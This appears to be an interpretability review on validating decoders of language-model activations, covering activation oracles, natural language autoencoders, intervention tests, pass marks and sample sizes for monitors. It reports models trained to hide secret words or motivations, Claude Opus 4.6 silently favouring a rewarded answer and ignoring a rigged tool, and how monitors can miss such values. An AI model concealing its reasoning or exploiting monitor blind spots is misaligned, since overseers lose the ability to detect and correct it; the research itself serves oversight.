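When a probe outputs "5" for Alice's problem, an experimenter can predict what should happen after replacing it with Ben's 11. A language model used as a decoder might instead describe the same latent thought as "Alice has 5 red balls left, so add the 8 blue ones; this looks like a routine school exercise." This description contains two values, an operation, and an assessment of the question, so one successful swap can't validate all of it.

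Some of the claims also lack a causal model that predicts the result of a swap. Changing the 5 to 11 should change the answer to 19, but it's unclear what should change if the model stopped treating the question as routine. Until someone specifies what the model would then do differently, no result can count against the claim. Vague claims are also hard to test. "The model is doing arithmetic" is true of every ball problem, so any result of a swap between two of them is compatible with it.

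### How activation oracles learn to describe activations

An activation oracle usually starts as a copy of the model it will read. Karvonen and colleagues give it a prompt that contains a question and one placeholder for each activation. In an early layer of the oracle, they add the activation *v* to the hidden state *h* at its placeholder, after rescaling it to the same length as *h*:

*h*_new = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖.

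The oracle learns from about a million training examples of three kinds. It answers questions about the instructions a chat assistant received, answers yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment is positive), and predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations. The correct answers all come from the text or its labels, so the training rewards the oracle for recovering information whether or not the model that produced the activations uses it.

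Oracles can recover information that isn't in the model's input text. Karvonen and colleagues tested one on 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The prompts didn't contain the word, but the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This is good evidence that the word is present in the activations.

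### Nearby text and the oracle's own knowledge

More than half of the training examples involve predicting nearby text, so an oracle may reconstruct that text from the activations and answer from it. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda call this text inversion in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered only the topic and guessed the uncertainty. Jakkli and colleagues also found many answers hard to check. A language model they used as a judge rated 49% of 77 answers vague or generic.

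To control for text inversion, they looked for cases where the nearby text was the same but the model's situation differed. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model word problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They then collected 54 neutral phrases that appeared in its written reasoning for both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. It may have failed because the activations over such phrases don't contain the information. A probe that could distinguish the two versions from the same activations would rule out this explanation.

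In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues edited the model's earlier reasoning but kept the tokens that the oracle read. The model had originally used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and they replaced this with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the tokens it was reading. Across 15 edited runs, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

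An oracle can also answer from what it already knows. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles whether Chinese models were concealing facts about politically sensitive topics. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more when given no activations than when given real ones. The conference version of their study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this no-activation comparison as a standard check, along with tasks that text inversion can't solve.

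The oracle may also draw a conclusion that the model hasn't drawn. The AI company Anthropic, some of whose researchers helped to develop activation oracles, gives the example of a model that has noticed several clues about a user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess where people come from could infer it from those clues itself. The linear probe that subtracts 2 from 7 has the same fault, but an oracle can make far more complex inferences.

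An oracle can also fail to report something that is present because of what it inherits from the model it is built on. *When activation oracles learn not to read* found that oracles built on word-hiding models rarely recovered the word their own model was hiding. An oracle's failure to report a value is therefore weak evidence that the value is absent.

Text inversion may still be a problem for latent thoughts, even though they have no written text of their own, because they can attend to the question. An oracle may be able to reconstruct Alice's question from a latent thought and solve it. Here too, problems that the model gets wrong can help to show whether the oracle reads a value from the latent thought or computes its own.

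### Can better training fix the oracles?

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, which Karvonen co-wrote, describes training meant to reduce text inversion. The training adds questions about what a model writes later in its reasoning. Another language model writes these questions to be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the activations. Together with changes such as reading several layers at once, this training raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

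The paper also argues that earlier evaluations underrated oracles. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question, which hides differences in how strongly they favour "Yes". On a test of whether a user's preference had influenced an answer, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, but its AUROC was 0.83. This bias can't fully explain the poor results of Jakkli and colleagues, who had already used AUROC for their own version of the task and found 0.60 at best.

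Another remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the replies agree. On the secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. The method filters out random guesses but not text inversion, because an oracle that always infers the answer from the question will also give consistent replies.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* predicts that oracles will be particularly useful for latent reasoners, where there is no written reasoning to read, but doesn't test them on one. The experiments that Karvonen and Jakkli describe also used ordinary models.

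### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need questions with known answers. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a decoder whose main training stage doesn't. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer *V* receives an activation *h* and describes it in words, and the reconstructor *R* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to minimise the average of

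‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

Slava Chalnev developed a similar method independently, which he describes in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early runs, some verbalizers learned to write garbled text that the reconstructor could still use to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first have Anthropic's language model Claude summarize the text, and train both models on the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%.

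Like oracles, NLAs can find things that aren't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to 12 models that were hiding a word, and the word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead used an NLA to describe the difference between the activations of a word-hiding model and those of the original model. This recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

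### Edit, rebuild and steer

The reconstructor also makes it possible to turn a sentence into an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Record the activation *h* at one token, and have the verbalizer describe it.
2. Edit the description to change one idea.
3. Rebuild an activation from the original description and another from the edited one.
4. Subtract the first from the second to get a direction *d*.
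5. Run the model again, replace *h* with *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × *d*/‖*d*‖, and check whether the behaviour changes as the edit predicts.

The number *α* sets the strength of the intervention. Neither reconstruction is perfect, but taking their difference cancels the errors they share.

Their first example tests whether Claude Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes. The model reads a line of verse that ends in "grab it" and must write the next one. At the line break, the descriptions already mention a rabbit, and the model then ends its line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description throughout, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines barely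 made sense.

This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the edited description contains the word "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the push may simply have made the model more likely to write about mice. When they replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but in that test the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

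When adding a direction works but replacing the entire state doesn't, the direction may be dormant. But the replacement here was an approximate reconstruction, so it may have failed because it had lost something the model needed. A better control would be to insert a real activation from a couplet that the model does finish with "mouse".

The second example avoids the problem with the word "mouse". The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the same activation, averaged the resulting directions, and repeated the procedure ten times. Pushing along the average direction produced more odd answers than pushing along a random direction, and every answer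 was still a number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that precedes the choice of number. Another explanation is that the push weakened the information about the reward. Without the line of code, the model always gives an odd number, so losing that information would lead to the same answers as believing in a penalty. An edit under which numbers above 50 earn the reward would distinguish the two explanations. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

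A third case involves a hidden intermediate result, though in an ordinary model. Opus 4.6 worked on a problem whose answer is 491, using a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that.

The team checked this with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to the output. The graphs also showed the model relying more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. This agreement is useful because the two methods are so different, but swapping in a precomputed answer from another problem would be a better test, because gradients can mislead. They did so for RoT, the model that worked equally well with thoughts from any problem.

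### What the reconstruction score misses

Editing and steering takes a lot of work for each description, whereas every description comes with a reconstruction score. It is tempting to treat a high score as evidence that the description is true. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by changing one claim at a time. If *S* is the score, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, then

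grounding of a claim = *S*(description) − *S*(description with that claim made false).

A claim counts as grounded if its falsification lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold.

Dingeto audited a publicly released NLA for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its descriptions scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at a more lenient threshold of 0.02. Rewording whole descriptions lowered the score only to 0.75, while masking all their content words lowered it to 0.04. So the score depends mainly on a description's gist and hardly at all on any one detail.

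The true share of grounded claims may be higher because the test isn't very sensitive. In one check, Dingeto knew which topic the activation encoded, and the test recovered it only 28% of the time. The test also depends on careful editing. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68% of cases, and its oversized edits made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The audit used a different editor, which got 99% right.

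*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a geometric explanation of why a false claim costs so little. A reconstruction is already some distance *e* from the real activation. Falsifying one claim moves it a further distance *m*, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error (87.8 degrees at one token). By Pythagoras, the new error is about

√(*e*² + *m*²) ≈ *e* + *m*²/(2*e*).

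If *e* is 1 and *m* is 0.1, the error grows to only 1.005. In the paper's measurements, one false claim added 0.06 degrees to the error, while a description of a different activation added 23.86 degrees.

The descriptions therefore identified their own activations perfectly, but the score barely separated true descriptions from ones with a single false claim. Its AUROC on that task had a 95% interval of 0.471 to 0.728, which includes chance but is also consistent with a weak signal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that, in general, reconstruction ranks descriptions only by how close their wording brings the rebuilt vector to the original. A false account of what a state does can score as well as the true one if its wording brings the vector just as close. An intervention can distinguish the two accounts because they predict different behaviour.

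*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) shows that true details can't improve the reconstruction score if they narrow down the possible activations without changing their average. Suppose a description leaves 3, 4, 6 and 7 as equally likely values for a stored number. The best single guess, measured by squared error, is 5. Learning whether the number is in the pair 4 and 6 or the pair 3 and 7 rules out half of the options, but the best guess is still 5 either way. Training a verbalizer on reconstruction therefore doesn't reward it for including that detail.

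### False words that carry information

A verbalizer and its reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which false words help rebuild the activation. Dingeto found this in small models trained on made-up stories whose facts he controlled. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer placed her at a market with a mirror, and the description still scored 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score, so the reconstructor was relying on both false words.

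All five of Dingeto's standard training runs produced such codes. He exposed them by scoring the same descriptions with a reconstructor that had never been trained on that verbalizer's output. The share of coded words that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded.

Private codes are a problem for the edit-and-rebuild test too. If "market" is the pair's code for a forest, changing "market" to "beach" could make the model act less as if Mia were in a forest. A researcher who saw the behaviour change might wrongly conclude that the model had believed Mia was at a market.

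Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. These checks would catch a code that depends on exact wording or order, but they could miss one like Dingeto's, because translation preserves the meaning of a word like "market". An independently trained reconstructor is a better check, although Dingeto's evidence comes from tiny models and simple stories, and large NLAs may behave differently.

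### How the developers defend their descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs often invent details. They found that deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so they consider the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim. Claims about a text's theme are more often true than claims about specifics, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore advises reading descriptions for themes and confirming them with other methods.

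That advice is sensible for an auditor who wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested. It's less helpful for latent reasoning on arithmetic, where the theme is obvious from the question and only the details are of interest, such as whether the number is 5 or 6.

The developers' best argument is that readings can be useful before anyone has verified them, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe also argue about decoding latent thoughts. In one Anthropic test, an automated auditor investigated a model that researchers had given a hidden motivation. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% with only other tools.

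Dingeto instead trains the model being read to keep chosen facts readable by a linear probe, which can then be used to check what the verbalizer writes. In a 160-million-parameter model, 44% of the verbalizer's stated words were true with this training, up from 6%. However, patching the site where the model stored those facts barely affected its behaviour, so the method has the same limitation as decoders trained together with latent thoughts.

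### A claim-by-claim test for one sentence

These methods can be combined to test the description of Alice's latent thought. The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment, and it assumes that someone has trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on the thoughts of a latent reasoner.

The first step is to check that the description depends on the thought. If the verbalizer also receives the question, the experimenter gives it Alice's question with Ben's thought, and it should write "11". With no thought, it shouldn't be able to write "5". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of check, keeping the list of candidate concepts fixed and swapping the state given to the decoder. This kind of check tests only the decoder, since the model's own run doesn't change.

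A second check detects vague descriptions. *Understanding Confabulation* has a separate language model make predictions from descriptions and compares the results with those from mismatched descriptions. Here, the separate model could try to predict Alice's answer from the description of her thought and then from the description of Ben's. If it does equally well with both, the description of Alice's thought contains nothing specific enough to test.

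The experimenter then splits the description into claims and edits them one at a time.

| Claim | Edit | Answer if the claim is right | Answer if the edit only promotes the new number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 red balls left | 5 becomes 11 | 11 + 8 = 19 | 11 |
| 8 blue balls | 8 becomes 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 12 |
| The next step adds them | "add the 8" becomes "subtract from the 8" | 8 − 5 = 3 | Not applicable |
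| The question looks routine | None yet | No prediction | Not applicable |

None of the predicted answers appears in the edited descriptions, so these edits avoid the problem with "mouse". If the answer stays at 13 after the second edit, the model may be taking the number of blue balls from the question. The "8" would then be true but not a faithful readout of this thought. The third edit may well fail for a similar reason, since the instruction to add could come from the question or the model's weights. The fourth claim can't be tested until someone names a behaviour that depends on it.

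Each edit needs controls. Changing "5" to "five", or "balls" to "coins", should leave the answer at 13. A push of the same size in a random direction shouldn't produce 19. The experimenter should also repeat the test with an independently trained reconstructor, in case the original pair shares a private code, and confirm that the edit changed only one claim.

Finally, the experimenter compares the edit with an ordinary swap that puts Ben's real thought into Alice's run. If both change the answer to 19, the evidence for the 5 no longer depends on the reconstructor alone. If only the swap works, the reconstructor probably can't encode the number precisely enough. This is quite likely, given how little NLA scores depend on details. If only the edit works, it may have created a state that the model never produces, or used a direction that is normally dormant.

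Claims about strategy deserve particular suspicion, as the readings of Bhatia, Blank and Nanda showed, because they make a description sound like an explanation. For Alice's problem, a description might correctly give 5 and 8 but be wrong that the model adds them. If the model instead computes 15 − 2, the first edit in the table would reveal the error, because the answer would stay at 13.

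## How much agreement should count as a faithful readout?

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, finds that the field lacks standard evaluations and that its methods use incompatible metrics. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines that would require every study to report its thresholds. People who test latent reasoners choose their own thresholds, which differ partly because they support different claims.

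### The pass marks in use

Ding and colleagues give the most explicit thresholds for latent reasoners. In their cache test, a site counts as the carrier of a computation if inserting its contents from the source problem makes the predicted answer win on at least 80% of pairs, while doing the same at the main rival site makes it win on at most 25%. To show that the model also needs the site, they require that corrupting it lower the original answer's win rate by at least 50 percentage points. They apply these thresholds only where the model solves at least 80% of the unpatched problems.

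*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) sets a much lower threshold for a different intervention, the copy-controlled clamp. The clamp replaces only the part of a hidden state that seems to encode a computed value, leaving out directions that carry copies of the question's numbers. The paper counts the model as using the value if the share of pairs with the predicted output is at least 10 percentage points higher under the clamp than under the same edit to a random subspace, and the confidence interval for that difference lies above zero.

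Shalev Merin's second test, the relay patch, replaces the whole state at every position between an intermediate equation and the answer. The table also includes the subset search that Li, Tan and colleagues use to find inputs on which an account works.

| Test | Pass mark | Other verdicts | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache test, transfer | Predicted answer wins on at least 80% of pairs, and on at most 25% from the main rival site | No carrier named | The site nearly always suffices |
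| Cache test, corruption | Original answer wins at least 50 points less often | Partial evidence at most | The model needs the site |
| Copy-controlled clamp | Gain of at least 10 points over a random subspace, interval above zero | "Not used" if the interval ends below 2 points, otherwise "unclear" | The model uses the value at all |
| Relay patch | Predicted answer on at least 10% of pairs, interval above zero | "Not held" if the interval ends below 2%, otherwise "unclear" | The positions carry the value at least sometimes |
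| Subset search | Swaps work in both directions for at least 98% of pairs in the subset | Input left out of the subset | The account holds almost fully on those inputs |

A site that redirects 30% of answers fails the cache test but could easily pass the threshold for the clamp. Ding and colleagues found a similar case in the three new CODI models they trained. Copying the cached thoughts redirected between 21% and 43% of answers, so they did not name a carrier. If a random control redirected few answers, the same figures would be good evidence that the models make some use of their thoughts. Both conclusions could be right, but a decoder that read only those thoughts would often miss what determined the answer.

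A large drop in accuracy is a poor pass mark on its own. RoT's accuracy collapsed when Wei and colleagues deleted its latent thoughts, but RoT did almost as well with another problem's thoughts as with its own. RoT would also fail a rule that required a 50-point drop, because its accuracy could fall by at most 43 points. Requiring an absolute drop makes sense only if the model must also do the task well before the intervention.

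### From a raw score to a normalised one

Suppose a decoder reads the number of red balls Alice has left from a particular subspace of a latent thought. Researchers swap that subspace between problems, and the answer changes as predicted on 60% of pairs. To interpret the 0.60, they need to know what an arbitrary edit achieves and what the site can achieve at most. Say that swapping a random subspace of equal size works on 2% of pairs, and swapping the whole state works on 90%. Then

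normalised agreement = (decoded subspace − random control) / (whole-state patch − random control)

= (0.60 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 0.66.

The decoded subspace therefore has about two thirds of the effect that the site can have. This ratio isn't the probability that any one reading is faithful. It also doesn't show that the two swaps succeed on the same pairs, since success rates of 60% and 90% guarantee only that both succeed on at least 50% of pairs.

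Shalev Merin's validation experiments provide real figures, though from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model. The random control scored 0.00 in all of them. One token before the model wrote an intermediate digit, the clamp worked on 61% of pairs and the whole-state patch on 95%, which gives a normalised score of 0.64. At the written digit, which the model reads four tokens later, the clamp worked on 81% and the patch on 89%, for a score of 0.91. In a third task, the model had to name the capital of a given city's country. The clamp on the unwritten country worked on 79% of pairs and the whole-state patch on 85%, for a score of 0.93.

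So a test can score 0.64 just before the model writes the value being tested, possibly because the clamp leaves out directions shared with the copied inputs, and those directions may hold part of the value. A pass mark of 0.90 would have rejected a value that the model was certainly about to use.

The normalised score can also be far too high. If the random control scores 0.02, the decoded subspace 0.05 and the whole state 0.06, the result is 0.75, even though the site barely affects the answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with a similar ratio for circuits, which are sets of components thought to carry out a task. Drawing a new sample of test problems could typically move a circuit's score by 5.6 points, but in one case, where the denominator was close to zero, it could move the score by about 122 points. Researchers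 should therefore require a minimum whole-state effect before dividing by it. Shalev Merin's relay test has a similar requirement, giving a verdict only if replacing the operand's own token redirects at least 30% of answers.

Clipping can also distort the average. Asiaee clips each pair's recovered effect to between 0 and 1, because the confidence bounds described below require bounded scores. If a patch recovers 0.2 on half of the pairs and −0.2 on the other half, the true average is 0, but the clipped average is 0.1. Clipping also hides any overshoot beyond the clean run, so the unclipped scores should be published too.

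### What counts as chance

In the cache test, the model usually chooses among four answers, so random guessing would score 25%. But a swap with no effect scores close to 0%, because the model keeps its original answer. A swap from an unrelated source scores higher than both. In CODI-GPT2, the model chose the predicted answer on about 35% of pairs with an unrelated source and on 99% with the exact source.

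A source that shared only the final answer scored 40%, which is 15 points above the 25% chance rate but only 5 points above the 35% scored by an unrelated source. On a scale where 35% counts as 0 and 99% counts as 1, its score is (0.40 − 0.35) / (0.99 − 0.35), or about 0.08. The baseline therefore has to come from a control run, not from the number of options.

### Written reasoning as a reference

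Researchers can check how sensitive a test is by running it on reasoning that the model writes out, but they first need evidence that the model uses those written steps. According to *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), changing a relevant step should systematically change the answer, and extra computation without that step's content should not have the same effect. The model also shouldn't have determined its answer before it reaches the step. The same conditions apply to latent thoughts.

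In the twin test, models followed inserted written steps on 97% of pairs, so an insensitive test doesn't explain the low scores for latent thoughts. But 97% would be an unreasonably high pass mark for latent thoughts, because the inserted written steps were always correct, whereas a latent model had to produce the source thought itself. A latent model might also take part of the value from a thought and part from the cached question, in which case we should expect a lower score at either site even if the readout is faithful.

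### Should problems the model gets wrong count?

Shalev Merin's relay tests, like the work of Li, Tan and colleagues, include only problems that the model answers correctly. Qwen2.5-7B solves 76% of that study's problems without written steps, so the results exclude about a quarter of them.

This choice can more than double a score. In the twin test, counting only the pairs where the model could solve both problems raised FLaRe's stage 1 score from 40% to 91%. The 91% figure is better evidence about how FLaRe works when its computation succeeds, while the 40% figure is a better guide to how often the expected answer will appear.

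Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 problems, and a readout passes its test on 95% of those but only 40% of the rest. The overall pass rate is (760 + 80) / 1,000 = 84%. Reporting only the 95% would hide that the readout fails on most of the problems the model gets wrong, which is where someone is most likely to want a readout.

Muratore and Mathis instead take the expected answer from the model itself, even when it is wrong, so their method doesn't need the correct answers. On science questions, a subspace trained this way matched the model's own answers better than one trained on the correct answers did.

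In latent reasoning, a final answer doesn't reveal the intermediate value. If the model's answer is that Ben has 22 balls instead of 23, the error may be in the count of his red balls or in the addition of the blue ones. Researchers could prompt the model for just the number of red balls Ben has left, but it might compute that number differently in the full problem. Until someone finds a better way to label these cases, it is safest to report solved and unsolved problems separately, with the number of each.

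### What an average can hide

IIA is an average, so a score of 95% could mean that an account fails occasionally on every kind of problem or always on one kind, such as problems where Alice gives away all her red balls. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) contrasts measures that average the error over interventions with measures that take the largest error. A worst-case measure will reflect a group of failures, but a single odd pair can give an otherwise accurate account a bad score.

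Li, Tan and colleagues look for the pattern in the failures. They treat each input as a point in a graph and link two points if swaps between them work in both directions. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. Finding the largest such group would take too long, so they start from each of the ten best-connected points in turn, add points one at a time, and keep the largest group they find. They then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

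This can lead to a better account. In the "(A and B) or C" task, the search divided the inputs by whether "A and B" was true. When the researchers added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the search, they recovered the whole formula. They could also rule out an equivalent formula, "(A or C) and (B or C)", which they couldn't have done from ordinary answers alone.

A second experiment gave Gemma-2-2B ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled a cup. It tested the account that the model finds the position of the right statement and then looks up the name. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of all pairs, but the account held almost fully when the right statement was among the first three or came last. A classifier using only the position could pick out new inputs with an IIA of 90%, which rose to 98% with features of the model's internal state.

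In a third experiment, on the languages spoken in different cities, IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. The higher figure is weak evidence, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that does nothing would also pass. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. High IIA on a subset is good evidence for an account only if the subset contains many pairs for which the account predicts a changed answer.

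None of these models was a latent reasoner, but the method requires only a site to swap and a prediction. Anyone who applies it to latent thoughts should score the subset on new problems, because searching enough subsets will turn up some that score well by chance.

### How many runs does a claim need?

A score from 20 pairs is weaker evidence than the same score from 2,000. Ordinary confidence intervals can account for this, but they aren't valid if researchers stop testing when the results look convincing. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, instead uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often researchers check the results.

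The simpler version divides the permitted error *δ* over all possible stopping points. It allows an error of *δ*ₙ = 6*δ* / (π²*n*²) after *n* runs, and these amounts add up to *δ*. The margin around the observed score is then

√(ln(2/*δ*ₙ) / (2*n*)).

The other version treats the test as a series of bets. To test whether a true failure rate of 10% can be ruled out, a hypothetical gambler bets that the rate is lower. If the rate is 10%, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 5%. With the largest bet Asiaee allows, each success multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.05. After 62 successes in a row, the money has grown more than 20-fold, which rules out the 10% rate. Asiaee's procedure needs a slightly longer run because it begins with no bet and adjusts as it goes.

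The table gives the number of runs needed for 95% confidence when every run succeeds. The second column follows from the binomial distribution, and the other two come from Asiaee's experiments.

| Claim | Number of runs fixed in advance | Betting version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement above 90% | 29 | 64 | 889 |
| Agreement above 95% | 59 | 125 | 4,172 |

Imperfect agreement takes more runs to establish. A simplified image classifier agreed with the original on 98.4% of runs, but supporting a claim of 95% agreement took 342 runs, even with the betting version.

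Searching many sites also increases the number of runs needed. If researchers test all 72 combinations of thought and layer in a GPT-2 model and report the best, one simple correction divides the permitted error rate by 72. If the number of runs is fixed in advance, a 5-point margin then requires about 1,600 runs per site instead of 738.

These bounds cover only sampling uncertainty. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates that from uncertainty due to choices of method, such as how the experimenter corrupts the input. Asiaee found that the score could also depend on how agreement was measured. When each coordinate had a 50% chance of being swapped, one simplified network scored 0.67 if only the predicted class had to match, but 0.58 on a measure that compared the output probabilities. Both figures had tight bounds. Asiaee stresses that a bound can't show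 whether the chosen metric captures the model's real mechanism.

Ruling out rare failures takes far more runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% therefore takes 299 runs without a failure, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

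### Different uses need different evidence

For exploratory research, a decoder only needs to suggest ideas worth testing. A false lead wastes an experiment or two, so beating a suitable control on a few dozen problems may be enough. Requiring 80% transfer at this stage could lead researchers to discard a site that holds half of a value, which might be the most useful clue to where the other half is. Researchers should still call such a reading a hypothesis.

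The evidence for a published claim about mechanism has to rule out other explanations. This requires a swap for which the competing explanations predict different answers, a positive control, and evidence of whether the site is necessary for the model's answer. The score doesn't have to be close to 100%, as long as the claim is no stronger than the score supports. A score of 40% could support "this thought contributes to the count of red balls" well, but not "the model gets the count from this thought". The claim should also be limited to the checkpoints and problems tested, because models trained by the same method can store a value in different places.

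Validating a monitor for rare misconduct requires evidence from the rare cases. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a decoder could be right on 99.99% of runs while missing every instance of misconduct. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of instances takes 59 instances without a miss, which would take about 590,000 ordinary runs to collect. In practice, researchers would have to construct the cases, and would then need some reason to think that real misconduct produces similar latent thoughts.

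False alarms matter too. In a million runs, this model would misbehave about 100 times. If the decoder raised an alarm on 1% of the harmless runs, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so at least 99% of all alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if another system can easily check the alarms, but not if each alarm shuts down a service.

For a monitor, the most important figure is how often the decoder reveals a value when the model uses it. In the twin test, the logit lens found the new values on only 40% of the pairs where CODI's answer followed them. A monitor could still raise useful alarms from a reading that correlates with misconduct. But an accidental correlation may disappear on new kinds of problem, so evidence that the model uses the decoded value gives more reason to expect the alarms to keep working there.

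### Fixed thresholds or graded reports?

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that they limit researchers' freedom to reinterpret a disappointing result. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests, in which researchers state a null hypothesis and reject it only if it makes the result unlikely. Three of the tests are strict, and the other two are more flexible and let users design the null hypothesis. Shalev Merin's paper illustrates the risk of leaving the threshold open. Its first study of the looped model Ouro narrowly missed the preregistered threshold, and the threshold for the second study was set after that result. The paper discloses this, so readers can take it into account.

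Ding and colleagues varied the transfer threshold from 75% to 90% and the rival's limit from 10% to 30%, and all 12 verdicts they examined stayed the same. But nearly all the scores were close to 0% or 100%, so almost any threshold would have given the same verdicts. This check doesn't help with intermediate scores like those of the new CODI models.

In one version of Shalev Merin's relay test, the patch produced the partner problem's answer on about 8% of pairs. This is clearly above zero but below the 10% mark, so the verdict was "unclear". The case for graded reports is strongest for results like this, because readers learn more from the 8% than from the label.

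A label can also depend on which control the rule uses. In Ouro, patching the subspace for an intermediate sum produced the predicted digit in 1.7% of pairs, while patching the subspace for a difference that the problem didn't require did so in 3.2%. The preregistered rule compared these two rates, and the label was "not used". Compared with a random subspace alone, the sum had a small but detectable effect, and the label would have been "unclear".

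With graded reports, though, authors can describe almost any score favourably. It is best to fix a rule in advance for a particular decision and publish all the scores, so that people with other uses can apply their own rules. For example, an 80% threshold that works for naming a cache carrier may not be suitable for approving a monitor.

Researchers can also set a pass mark using cases where they know the answer. Shalev Merin did this for a separate test of whether a state holds a computed combination of the inputs or just a generic mixture of them. The highest score among 420 simulated mixtures was 0.19, so Shalev Merin multiplied that by 1.5 and rounded up to get a mark of 0.30. None of 420 new mixtures passed, though one of 270 did in a later setting. The test also passed at positions where a small model held the value but didn't use it, so the mark protected against only the kind of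 error that the simulations contained. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* recommends a similar approach, calibrating methods on transformers that a compiler has built from a known program.

### What a validation report should contain

The list below combines reporting advice from *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Asiaee and Shalev Merin with the points argued above. It is not an existing standard. It also follows *Position* (2026), which audits ten interpretability papers and argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

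- The decoded claim, the use it is meant to support, and a result that would count against it.
- The model checkpoint, training seed, decoder and exact site.
- How the researchers chose the problems, how many the model solved, and separate scores for solved and unsolved problems.
- The intervention, the rule for choosing sources, and how often the account predicted a changed answer.
- How often the decoder read the source's value, how often the answer followed it, and how often both happened on the same pair.
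- Raw scores for the decoded subspace, a random subspace, an unrelated source, the whole state and a positive control, with any normalised score beside them.
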